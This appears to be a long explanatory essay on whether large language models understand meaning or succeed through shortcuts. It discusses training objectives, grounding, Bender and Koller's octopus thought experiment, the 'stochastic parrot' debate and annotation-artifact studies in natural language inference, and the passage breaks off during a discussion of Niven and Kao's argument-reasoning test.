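# Do large language models understand meaning, or succeed through spurious correlations?

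## How language models are trained, and what understanding, grounding and shortcuts mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its main part is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about whether the models succeed at these tasks because they grasp meaning or because they use statistical regularities that happen to yield right answers.

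It is hard to tell from a correct answer whether a language model understands, because a stored association can produce the same answer as reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". A person who gives this answer has probably gone through two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But "Dallas" and "Austin" occur together in many documents, so a program that had stored only that association, plus a cue that the name of a capital should follow, would produce the same word.

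To decide between them, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the network. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts and traced which patterns drove which others. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. They also found traces of a shortcut alongside it. When they suppressed the Texas pattern and switched on the California pattern, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers call such a change an intervention. This one is good evidence that the two-step route was real, because it acted on the model itself and changed the answer in the way the explanation predicts. But it is evidence about only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

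### Predicting the next token

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network starts with random weights and works through an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did.

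Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston", and that after the words about Dallas the network gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, we raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their total is 11.11, so "Austin" gets 0.67, "Dallas" 0.24 and "Houston" 0.09. If the text continues with "Austin", the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is the negative logarithm of 0.67, or about 0.41. If it continues with "Houston", the loss is 2.41. In the "Austin" case, training raises the score of "Austin" and lowers the other two, each in proportion to its error. If it corrects by the full error, the score of "Austin" goes up by 0.33, its probability rises to 0.77, and the loss falls to 0.26. In a real network, the correction changes the weights, so it also shifts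 the predictions for many other sentences. To generate text, the trained model picks a token, adds it to the input and predicts again.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A network that has stored the pair Dallas–Austin and a network that first works out the state incur the same loss on this sentence if they give "Austin" the same probability. Training can favour one over the other only if the corpus contains other sentences on which their losses differ. In a large corpus that mentions thousands of cities, learning a general procedure may well be a more efficient way to lower the loss than storing every pair separately. So knowing that a model learned by predicting text does not tell us whether it stored its answers or works them out.

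### What later training adds

Few companies publish how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage for a family of open models. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with a list of further questions, since a web page might contain such a list.

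Developers correct this with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the base model on examples of requests with suitable responses. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a more select collection. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the older model OLMo 2, lists the objective at each stage of training, and instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, computed only over the tokens of the response.

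Training with human feedback does change the objective, from predicting the next word in a corpus to producing responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they like better. In the best-known version, developers train a second network to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model towards responses that this network scores highly. The judgements are still about text, however, and they add information about the world only to the extent that the people making them know something about it.

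In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model has no human text to imitate. It writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the result with the known solution or by running the code. Each attempt earns +1 or −1, and training then makes the better attempts more probable (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Success therefore depends on something outside the wording. Models that developers train in this way to write out long working before they answer are called reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, the reasoning version of their 32-billion-parameter model scores 78.1% and its predecessor, OLMo 2 Instruct, scores 0.9%. The gap does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, because the predecessor had also gone through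 some of it, on a narrower range of tasks, and the two models also differ in their pretraining data and fine-tuning examples. A check on the final answer also has the same limitation as the next-token loss, since a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number still earns +1.

Images and tools extend what goes into the model. The objects in a photograph helped to cause its pattern of pixels, so a model that trains on images has a link to the world that a text-only model lacks, even if its objective is still to predict text, such as a caption. Tools let a system search the web, run code or change files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other software. This distinction matters because when a system with a calculator gets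 a sum right, the calculator may have done the arithmetic. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and can then no longer open it gets feedback from the world on the word "delete". They add that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text in its input, and changes the weights only if developers train on the record afterwards.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI systems since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Even a sound argument about systems that only predict text therefore needs an additional step before it applies to a current chatbot.

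### The terms of the debate

Form is the observable side of language, such as sounds, written marks or the six-character string "Austin". Meaning is what form conveys. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning more strictly as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent it can evoke. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want somebody to close the window. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out in the world. In the sentence about Dallas, "Austin" refers to the city in Texas, not the philosopher J. L. Austin.

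Grounding is a connection between words or internal states and things outside language, such as objects, perceptions or actions. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of "tickle", which people connect with a bodily sensation. Conceptual role is the pattern of relations and inferences that links one concept to others. For example, anyone who has the concept of a state capital can conclude from "Austin is the capital of Texas" that Houston is not. Much of the dispute is about whether meaning requires grounding or only conceptual role. If it requires grounding, it is hard to see how the words of a model that has only processed text could have meaning. If conceptual role is enough, text contains many of the relations a model would need. People can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether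 its words have meaning.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a feature and the right answer that does not hold for the task in general. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and her name appears near "United States" in many texts for reasons unrelated to the Olympics. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, so it succeeds on the usual test but fails when the correlation is gone. The rule "for an American film star, say the United States" works for Johansson, who was born in 1984, but fails for Emma Stone, who was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games.

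Yang and colleagues examined an earlier test of such two-step questions and found that 85% of its items were open to shortcuts. They built a new test, keeping only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. When the best models of 2024 knew both component facts and had to answer immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps, they combined the facts about 80% of the time if the unstated link between them was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. The models were the same and the questions were nearly the same kind, so a conclusion about one task may not hold even for a very similar one.

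The models did much better, and more evenly, when they could write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before a final answer, such as "Johansson was born in 1984; the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles; so the United States." Reasoning models now routinely write such text. It may sometimes record how the model reached its answer, but a model's description of its own working can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its internal activity instead showed a rough estimate of the size of the sum running in parallel with a lookup of the last digit. The model gave its description after the answer, so it was not strictly a chain of thought.

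Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data, as when a web page with the solutions to an exam ends up in the corpus. It can mislead researchers about the effects of training as well as about a model's ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which contaminated data made spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, as effective as true ones, presumably because the training only brought out answers the model had already stored. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. For example, sums in base 9 are a shift for a model that has seen almost only base 10.

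Calling a method statistical is not in itself an objection to it. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if vast systems of them produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. By the definition above, it would not, because a correlation that holds for the task in general is not spurious. Anyone who claims that a model uses a shortcut therefore needs to give an example where the shortcut fails.

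### Meaning and process

The word "understanding" covers two questions. The first, about meaning, is whether a system's words mean anything to the system itself or only to the people who read them. The second, about process, is whether the system gets its answers in a way that would hold up in new cases. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where some participants wanted a system that understands to have intentionality, meaning states that are about something. Others asked for robustness against inputs designed to confuse it, or for a grasp of causal relations. Intentionality belongs to the question about meaning, and robustness to the one about process. A grasp of causal relations is also mostly about process, since a rule that follows the causes should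 still work when the correlations change.

A sound method doesn't necessarily involve understanding meaning. Participants at the same workshop mentioned a man who won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French. His method works in new cases, since the letters differ in every game, but he doesn't know what the words he plays mean. Scrabble depends only on the form of words. It is much less clear whether anyone could give consistently good medical advice without knowing what the words mean, and much of the disagreement about language models concerns tasks of that sort.

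Someone can understand the words in a question and still answer it by an unsound process. Suppose a quiz contestant knows what "Olympics", "born" and "country" mean. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, she thinks "American, so probably the United States" and gets it right. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for Emma Stone, who is also American but was born in 1988, when South Korea hosted the Games.

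The questions also call for different evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a high score on a fixed test may come from memorised answers or surface cues. Evidence about how a model reaches its answers therefore has to come from altering the questions or examining the inside of the network. No experiment can settle the question of meaning until we define meaning. This discussion leaves out consciousness, or whether a system has any experiences at all, because that is a separate question from understanding.

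Researchers hold five views on these questions. On meaning, Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot learn it from text alone. They give the example of an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns the patterns in the messages without access to what they are about. Defenders of conceptual role hold instead that meaning lies in the relations between concepts and in the shared practice of a language community, and that a model can acquire it from the text that community has produced. On process, one group holds that models owe much of their success to shortcuts, including annotation artifacts, which are wordings in test questions that unintentionally hint at the answer. Another holds that models already have general intelligence, given the range and novelty of the problems they solve. The fifth view is that understanding comes in kinds and degrees, so the question of whether models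 understand has no single yes-or-no answer. Language researchers split almost evenly on that question in a 2022 survey.

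## The view that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Decades before large language models existed, philosophers were asking whether a machine could connect symbols to the things they refer to. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), argues that a system cannot do this by learning from text alone. *To Dissect an Octopus*, by Julian Michael (2020), traces that paper to a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018. The paper's main ideas come from two older thought experiments about Chinese.

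### The Chinese Room and the symbol grounding problem

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and pushes back the characters it prescribes. The rules are good enough that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker. Searle argues that he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system could understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know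 what a single character meant.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never reaches anything else. Harnad assumes that a purely symbolic system works only with the shapes of its symbols, and that linking a symbol to other meaningless symbols cannot give it a meaning. He concludes that at least some symbols must get their meaning elsewhere, and suggests that it comes from the ability to recognise things by the senses. A learner can then get many other meanings from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. Harnad's conclusion is weaker than Searle's, because it allows that a computer with the right sensors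 might understand.

### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. For example, "It's cold in here" is paired with both the intent to have the window closed and the intent to complain about the heating. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. The intent is always about something outside language, although this may be abstract, such as a bank account or an imaginary world.

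A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays the same in every context. The standing meaning of "It's cold in here" is roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. A listener starts with the standing meaning and uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller do not say what standing meanings are, but they require them to have interpretations, such as a way to check whether they are true in a model of the world.

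With these definitions, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language, whether a speaker's intent or a standing meaning that has an interpretation.
2. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.
3. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain only form.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out either M or C.
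5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Bender and Koller also predict that a sensitive enough test would expose a system without meaning. They think such a system would have to memorise infinitely many responses, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world. Searle, by contrast, assumed that the answers were perfect and still denied understanding. If a text-only system passes every test, the prediction is false, but the conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from text alone could still be true.

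The fourth premise, that form carries too little information, most needs support. Bender and Koller support it with thought experiments, and theorists have since tried to settle it with formal proofs.

### The octopus, the Java programs and the photographs

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. It may also notice that some words occur in similar contexts and treat them as roughly interchangeable. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

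Small talk goes well, because A mostly wants company and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. It recalls that B used to respond to messages about mangos and nails with praise, and sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but Bender and Koller point out that she alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O cannot help, and A would realize that she was not talking to B if she survived long enough.

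The story is convincing about reference, since someone who had only ever seen the word "coconut" could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It is less convincing about whether a system trained on text can give useful advice about bears. O has seen only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned a bear before, whereas a large language model trains on engineering manuals and wildlife guides. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, since O can listen for as long as it likes. This is a fair reply about whether O can ever connect words to objects, but the amount and variety of text matter a great deal to whether it can give such advice.

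*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separates the question of whether O understands English from the question of whether it has any internal representation of the islands. Some philosophers answer Bender and Koller by arguing that the relations among a model's internal states could match the relations among things in the world, and that this match could make the states represent those things.

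The other two tests show what is missing from the training data. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but it never sees a program run or any example of inputs and outputs. The testers then ask it to execute a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and separately on many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The testers show it a picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, but argue that they are unfair because the training left out meaning, since anyone who knows what Java code means can execute it and anyone who knows English can answer questions about a picture.

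Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. English-learning babies can learn to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months pick up a new word from someone attending to the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone, and that we should not expect machines to do so.

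This evidence supports the claim about children much better than the claim about machines. The babies failed to learn a difference between sounds from Mandarin television. That difference is a matter of form, which language models plainly do learn from passive exposure, so this limit on babies need not apply to models. The Dutch children watching German television could also see what people were talking about, and they still did not learn from it. If that is typical, children need interaction, and adding photographs to a model's training would not supply it.

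### Bender and Koller's concessions

Bender and Koller apply their conclusion only to systems trained solely on string prediction. They accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from labelled data, such as pairs of sentences marked "entailed" when the first implies the second, because the labels specify a relation that the sentences alone do not. They also accept that a model could learn meaning from text together with images or records of interaction, to the extent that these reflect what the speakers intended.

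Another case is unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right output for a given input. For example, a test might state that a function called "double" should return 8 when its input is 4. The Java code on GitHub contains many unit tests, so a learner could get partial grounding from them. Bender and Koller say that this would work only if a developer had equipped the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. It is not clear why this would be necessary, since a model lowers its loss on the line in the example by giving "8" a high probability, and one way to do this is to work out what the function does. Researchers have since trained models on programs to find out whether they learn to do this. If they do, the third premise is doubtful even for some text-only models, because a corpus of pure text would contain more than form in Bender and Koller's sense.

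Bender and Koller's argument is most vulnerable to evidence from translation. In 2018 researchers built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that one could then conclude instead that accurate translation does not require understanding. That answer is consistent, but if they gave it each time a model succeeded at a task that seemed to need meaning, no performance could count against their prediction.

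These concessions matter for current chatbots, whose training also includes human feedback, checkable answers and often images. Such systems are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, so the argument does not show that they lack meaning, or how much meaning the extra training gives them.

### How the prediction has fared

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It answered a plain request for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more careful prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist what to do. In one reply the survivalist told him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another to strap the sticks to his chest. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what the words meant.

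Current chatbots handle this request easily. They typically repeat the advice that park services publish, such as not to run, to back away slowly and to look as large as possible, and they may suggest using the sticks to make noise or fight back. GPT-2's failure was therefore poor evidence of a limit on what text can teach, since it may have failed largely because it was a small, early model. But the success of current chatbots does not show that text alone is enough, because they have also been trained in other ways. Nor does it show that they understand bears, since the advice is all over the web and a model could repeat it without working anything out. A request for help with a new device, like the catapult, would be a better test, provided nobody had published instructions for anything similar.

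Arithmetic is a cleaner case. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, counts this claim as a failed prediction and cites experiments in which small networks learned to add integers. Those networks learned by predicting the next token in written sums, so pictures and human feedback cannot explain their success.

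A defender could reply that a pocket calculator also adds correctly without knowing what "three" means. That is true and saves the claim that form does not provide meaning. But it undermines Bender and Koller's reason for choosing arithmetic, which they thought required interpreting words in terms of an external world of numbers. The calculator also shows what is wrong with their argument about memorising infinitely many responses. It can answer more sums than anyone could list because it has a procedure, and a system could have such a procedure whether or not it understands meaning.

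Guerzhoy also disputes the claim that meaning cannot be learned from text alone, even in principle. He compares O to an astronomer who sees only moving lights and has to infer what causes them. Many theories fit the data, including Earth-centred ones with enough added circles, and astronomers made progress by preferring simpler theories. O could likewise settle on the simplest account of the world above the sea that explains the messages. Guerzhoy grants that astronomers can choose what to observe and O cannot, but notes that Kepler relied heavily on data Tycho Brahe had already collected.

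The comparison is a good answer to the idea that a passive learner can never infer hidden causes. It is less good on reference, because Kepler could see the planets his theory was about, and O has only the signals. Guerzhoy suggests in his teaching questions that O might notice that some words become common when the tide is high, and build from there to conversations about physics. He recognises that using shared tides is a kind of cheating, since they ground some of the words, and asks whether constants such as π could serve instead. They might for mathematical words, but it is harder to see how π would help O learn what a word like "coconut" refers to.

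### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" made this view famous. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which mostly warns about the energy that large models use, the biases in their training data and the difficulty of documenting so much text. The paper also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning.

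Bender and colleagues deny that models understand, citing Bender and Koller's theoretical argument and experiments by Niven and Kao and by McCoy and colleagues, which found that some models of the time did much worse once researchers removed spurious cues from a test. They also explain why people think otherwise. When we read a fluent text, we automatically imagine someone who meant something by it, and Bender and colleagues argue that we supply the coherence we find in a model's output. They worry that this makes errors harder to spot, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

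They write that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, in a model of the reader's mind or in any model of the world, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a good reason to deny that the language model has intent, but it does not show that the network has no model of the world. Whether it has one depends on what it has learned, which researchers can investigate by examining its internal workings.

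Bender has since put the point more strongly. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, as reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that a model's output is correct "just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. If she meant that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, she was right. But a model's answers depend on the question, unlike a Magic 8 ball's, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers directly rewards correct ones.

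In a post of May 2026, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. She also granted that models trained on images together with text have a very thin understanding. This concession fits the definition of meaning she gave with Koller, since an image is something outside language, and it narrows the claim. If the phrase describes systems that learn only from form, a clever answer cannot refute it, but it also gives us no reason to expect such systems to fail. A description can still be inaccurate, and "haphazardly" is a poor word for a process that reliably gets sums right. Bender also doubts that we should be asking about "AI" in general, and argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

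Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper (not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote with Krakauer), defended the phrase differently in a March 2026 post. She explained that models do not play back whole texts, but use what they have learned to repeat smaller pieces that are likely to come next. She wrote that the phrase was meant to name the mistake people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. Pointing out this mistake does not show that the model is unintelligent. Mitchell applied the phrase to language models, not to whole AI systems. The newsletter essay *on flocks* makes a similar exception for agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks in several steps, and calls them "stochastic flocks".

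### Manheim's seven claims

People often mean different things by "stochastic parrot". Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates seven claims and judges each one. He complains that critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without admitting it. The replies in the last column are ones a critic could make, except those from Manheim himself.

| Claim, with Manheim's name for it | Manheim's verdict | Possible reply |
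|---|---|---|
| Models are just Markov chains, which choose each token by its frequency after the preceding ones (Markovian) | Dead | A model with a fixed limit on its input is formally a Markov chain, with the whole input as its state. This does not tell us how it computes the probabilities. |
| Apparent competence is brittle and collapses under distribution shift (Optimization-Artifact) | Ill or dead | High scores on familiar tasks do not show this to be false. Only tests on unfamiliar ones can. |
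| Models use the wrong kind of internal process to count as reasoning (Unreasoning) | Ill or dead | A model may use a sound process on one task and a shortcut on a very similar one. |
| Models cannot revise their beliefs, because their weights stay fixed after training (Frozen) | Dead | What a model picks up in a conversation is usually lost afterwards unless other software saves it. |
| Models have no goals of their own (Teleological) | Ill | A model that pursues a user's goal may have none itself. |
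| Models cannot answer for what they assert (Social Normative) | Caged and unkillable | If meaning something requires taking responsibility for it, this is also an objection about meaning. |
| Models lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul (Spiritual) | Unkillable | Manheim says himself that serious critics do not hold this view. |

Manheim calls the Social Normative claim "caged" because he thinks it concerns a model's standing in society rather than its abilities. A system could reason perfectly and still have no such standing. He concludes that what remains of the parrot argument is a legitimate concern about accountability and an open empirical debate about how well models generalise.

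The division is useful, but Manheim judges some of the claims too quickly. He thinks the 2021 definition describes a Markov chain, but Bender and colleagues contrast current models with older ones that predicted each word from the few words before it. He also doesn't separately list the claim that words need a connection to things outside language, which is the main point of the octopus example. He cites evidence against the other claims, such as the finding that models develop partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they reason about. That evidence is relevant to the missing claim only if a representation that comes from text can count as a connection to things outside language.

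The easiest version of this view to test is that models rely only on superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without giving any examples. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so familiar word patterns often favored wrong answers. In tests with 50 outputs from each model for each rule, at least one model gave clear evidence of following each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. One model, a base version of Llama, showed a weaker shift in the right direction.

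These early results cover only some of the planned rules, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown only that some abstraction based on meaning exists, not that it is like human understanding. This finding is enough to refute the claim that superficial patterns explain everything a model does. It does not answer Bender and Koller, because both the rules and the models' answers were text, and one can follow the grammar of an invented language without knowing what its words refer to.

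### Language as too narrow a source of knowledge

In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that the limits of language models come from language more than from the machines. Language compresses information, and it works because speakers already share a great deal of knowledge that they never put into words. Much of what people know is nonverbal, such as how to tie a knot or what a familiar street looks like. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system that learns from language alone will have a shallow understanding, and will not approach human intelligence however long it trains.

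Browning and LeCun can accept that a model's words mean something and still hold that the model knows too little about the world, so their view does not depend on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. This makes their view easier to test, at least in part, since it implies that text-only models should do worst where people rely on knowledge they rarely write down. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) reports that LeCun still does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in the world.

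Manheim cites the success of models in competition and research mathematics as evidence that their abilities are not brittle. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view, because mathematicians write down most of what a learner needs. Physical tasks are a better test. If a model trained only on text could tell someone how to repair an unfamiliar machine as well as an experienced mechanic could, that would be strong evidence against his view. The same success by a model also trained on video would be consistent with it.

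## The view that models succeed through shortcuts

Even if a model can learn from text what words mean, a high score on a language test does not show that it used those meanings to answer. People who hold the shortcut view think that accidental clues in the tests explain much of the success of language models. They consider a high score weak evidence of understanding until someone has checked the test for such clues.

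### How a network learns a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as the real world. To show how one arises, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations rather than what they looked like.

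At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could have judged by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Researchers usually split a collection of examples at random and keep one part for testing. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot tell these three rules apart, because the test pictures have the same accidental pattern as the training pictures. A test can distinguish the rules only if it differs systematically from the training data. The pixel rule fails when the shapes change size, and the position rule fails when they move. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations about it.

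The same thing happens with real data. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. More scans from the same hospitals would not have helped, because they would have contained the same link between hospital and disease. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts.

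### Classifiers that read half the question

The best-known examples of shortcuts in language research come from a task called natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Many researchers thought this was a good test of understanding, because it seems to require knowing what both sentences mean.

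To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that the caption implied, one that it contradicted and one that was neutral. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers wrote each kind of sentence in habitual ways. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the worker wrote as the contradiction that she was *not* taking money for any of her sticks, and as the neutral sentence that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Across the dataset, words like "nobody" and "no" suggested a contradiction, and so did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. An added reason or purpose suggested a neutral sentence, and a general word such as "animal" in place of "dog" suggested an implication.

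Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it labelled about 53% correctly, compared with 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 87%, while the best published system, which could read both sentences, had scored 81%. Poliak and colleagues note that some of this success may come from knowledge of the world rather than spurious correlations. For example, one hypothesis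 states that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and someone who knows biology could guess the label without reading the premise. The method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a classifier on hypotheses alone to show how much a model can get right without the premise.

These programs show that the clues exist, but not that systems given both sentences rely on them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test into "easy" items, which their simple program had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems given both sentences scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this, but a system that used only the simple program's clues would have got nearly all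 the hard items wrong, so these systems must have used something else as well. It may have been a comparison of the two sentences or subtler clues.

The clues are hard to remove by deleting the easy items. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only under the other two labels and becomes a clue that the answer is *not* a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

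### The word "not" and the mirrored test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, showed a model succeeding through shortcuts on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong choice is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

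Niven and Kao tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further on examples from this dataset. Its best score in 20 runs was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. This surprised them, because nobody had given BERT the knowledge about monopolies and search engines that the items seem to require. They found that the word "not" was a useful clue. It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of items, and in those items that statement was the right choice 61% of the time.

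Suppose a test has 100 items with these proportions, and a rule always chooses the statement with "not". In 64 items, only one of the two statements contains the word, and the rule gets 39 of them right. It has to guess on the other 36 and gets about 18 right, for a total score of 57%. That is a weak score, but "not" was only one of many clues. Others included "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and a network can combine them.

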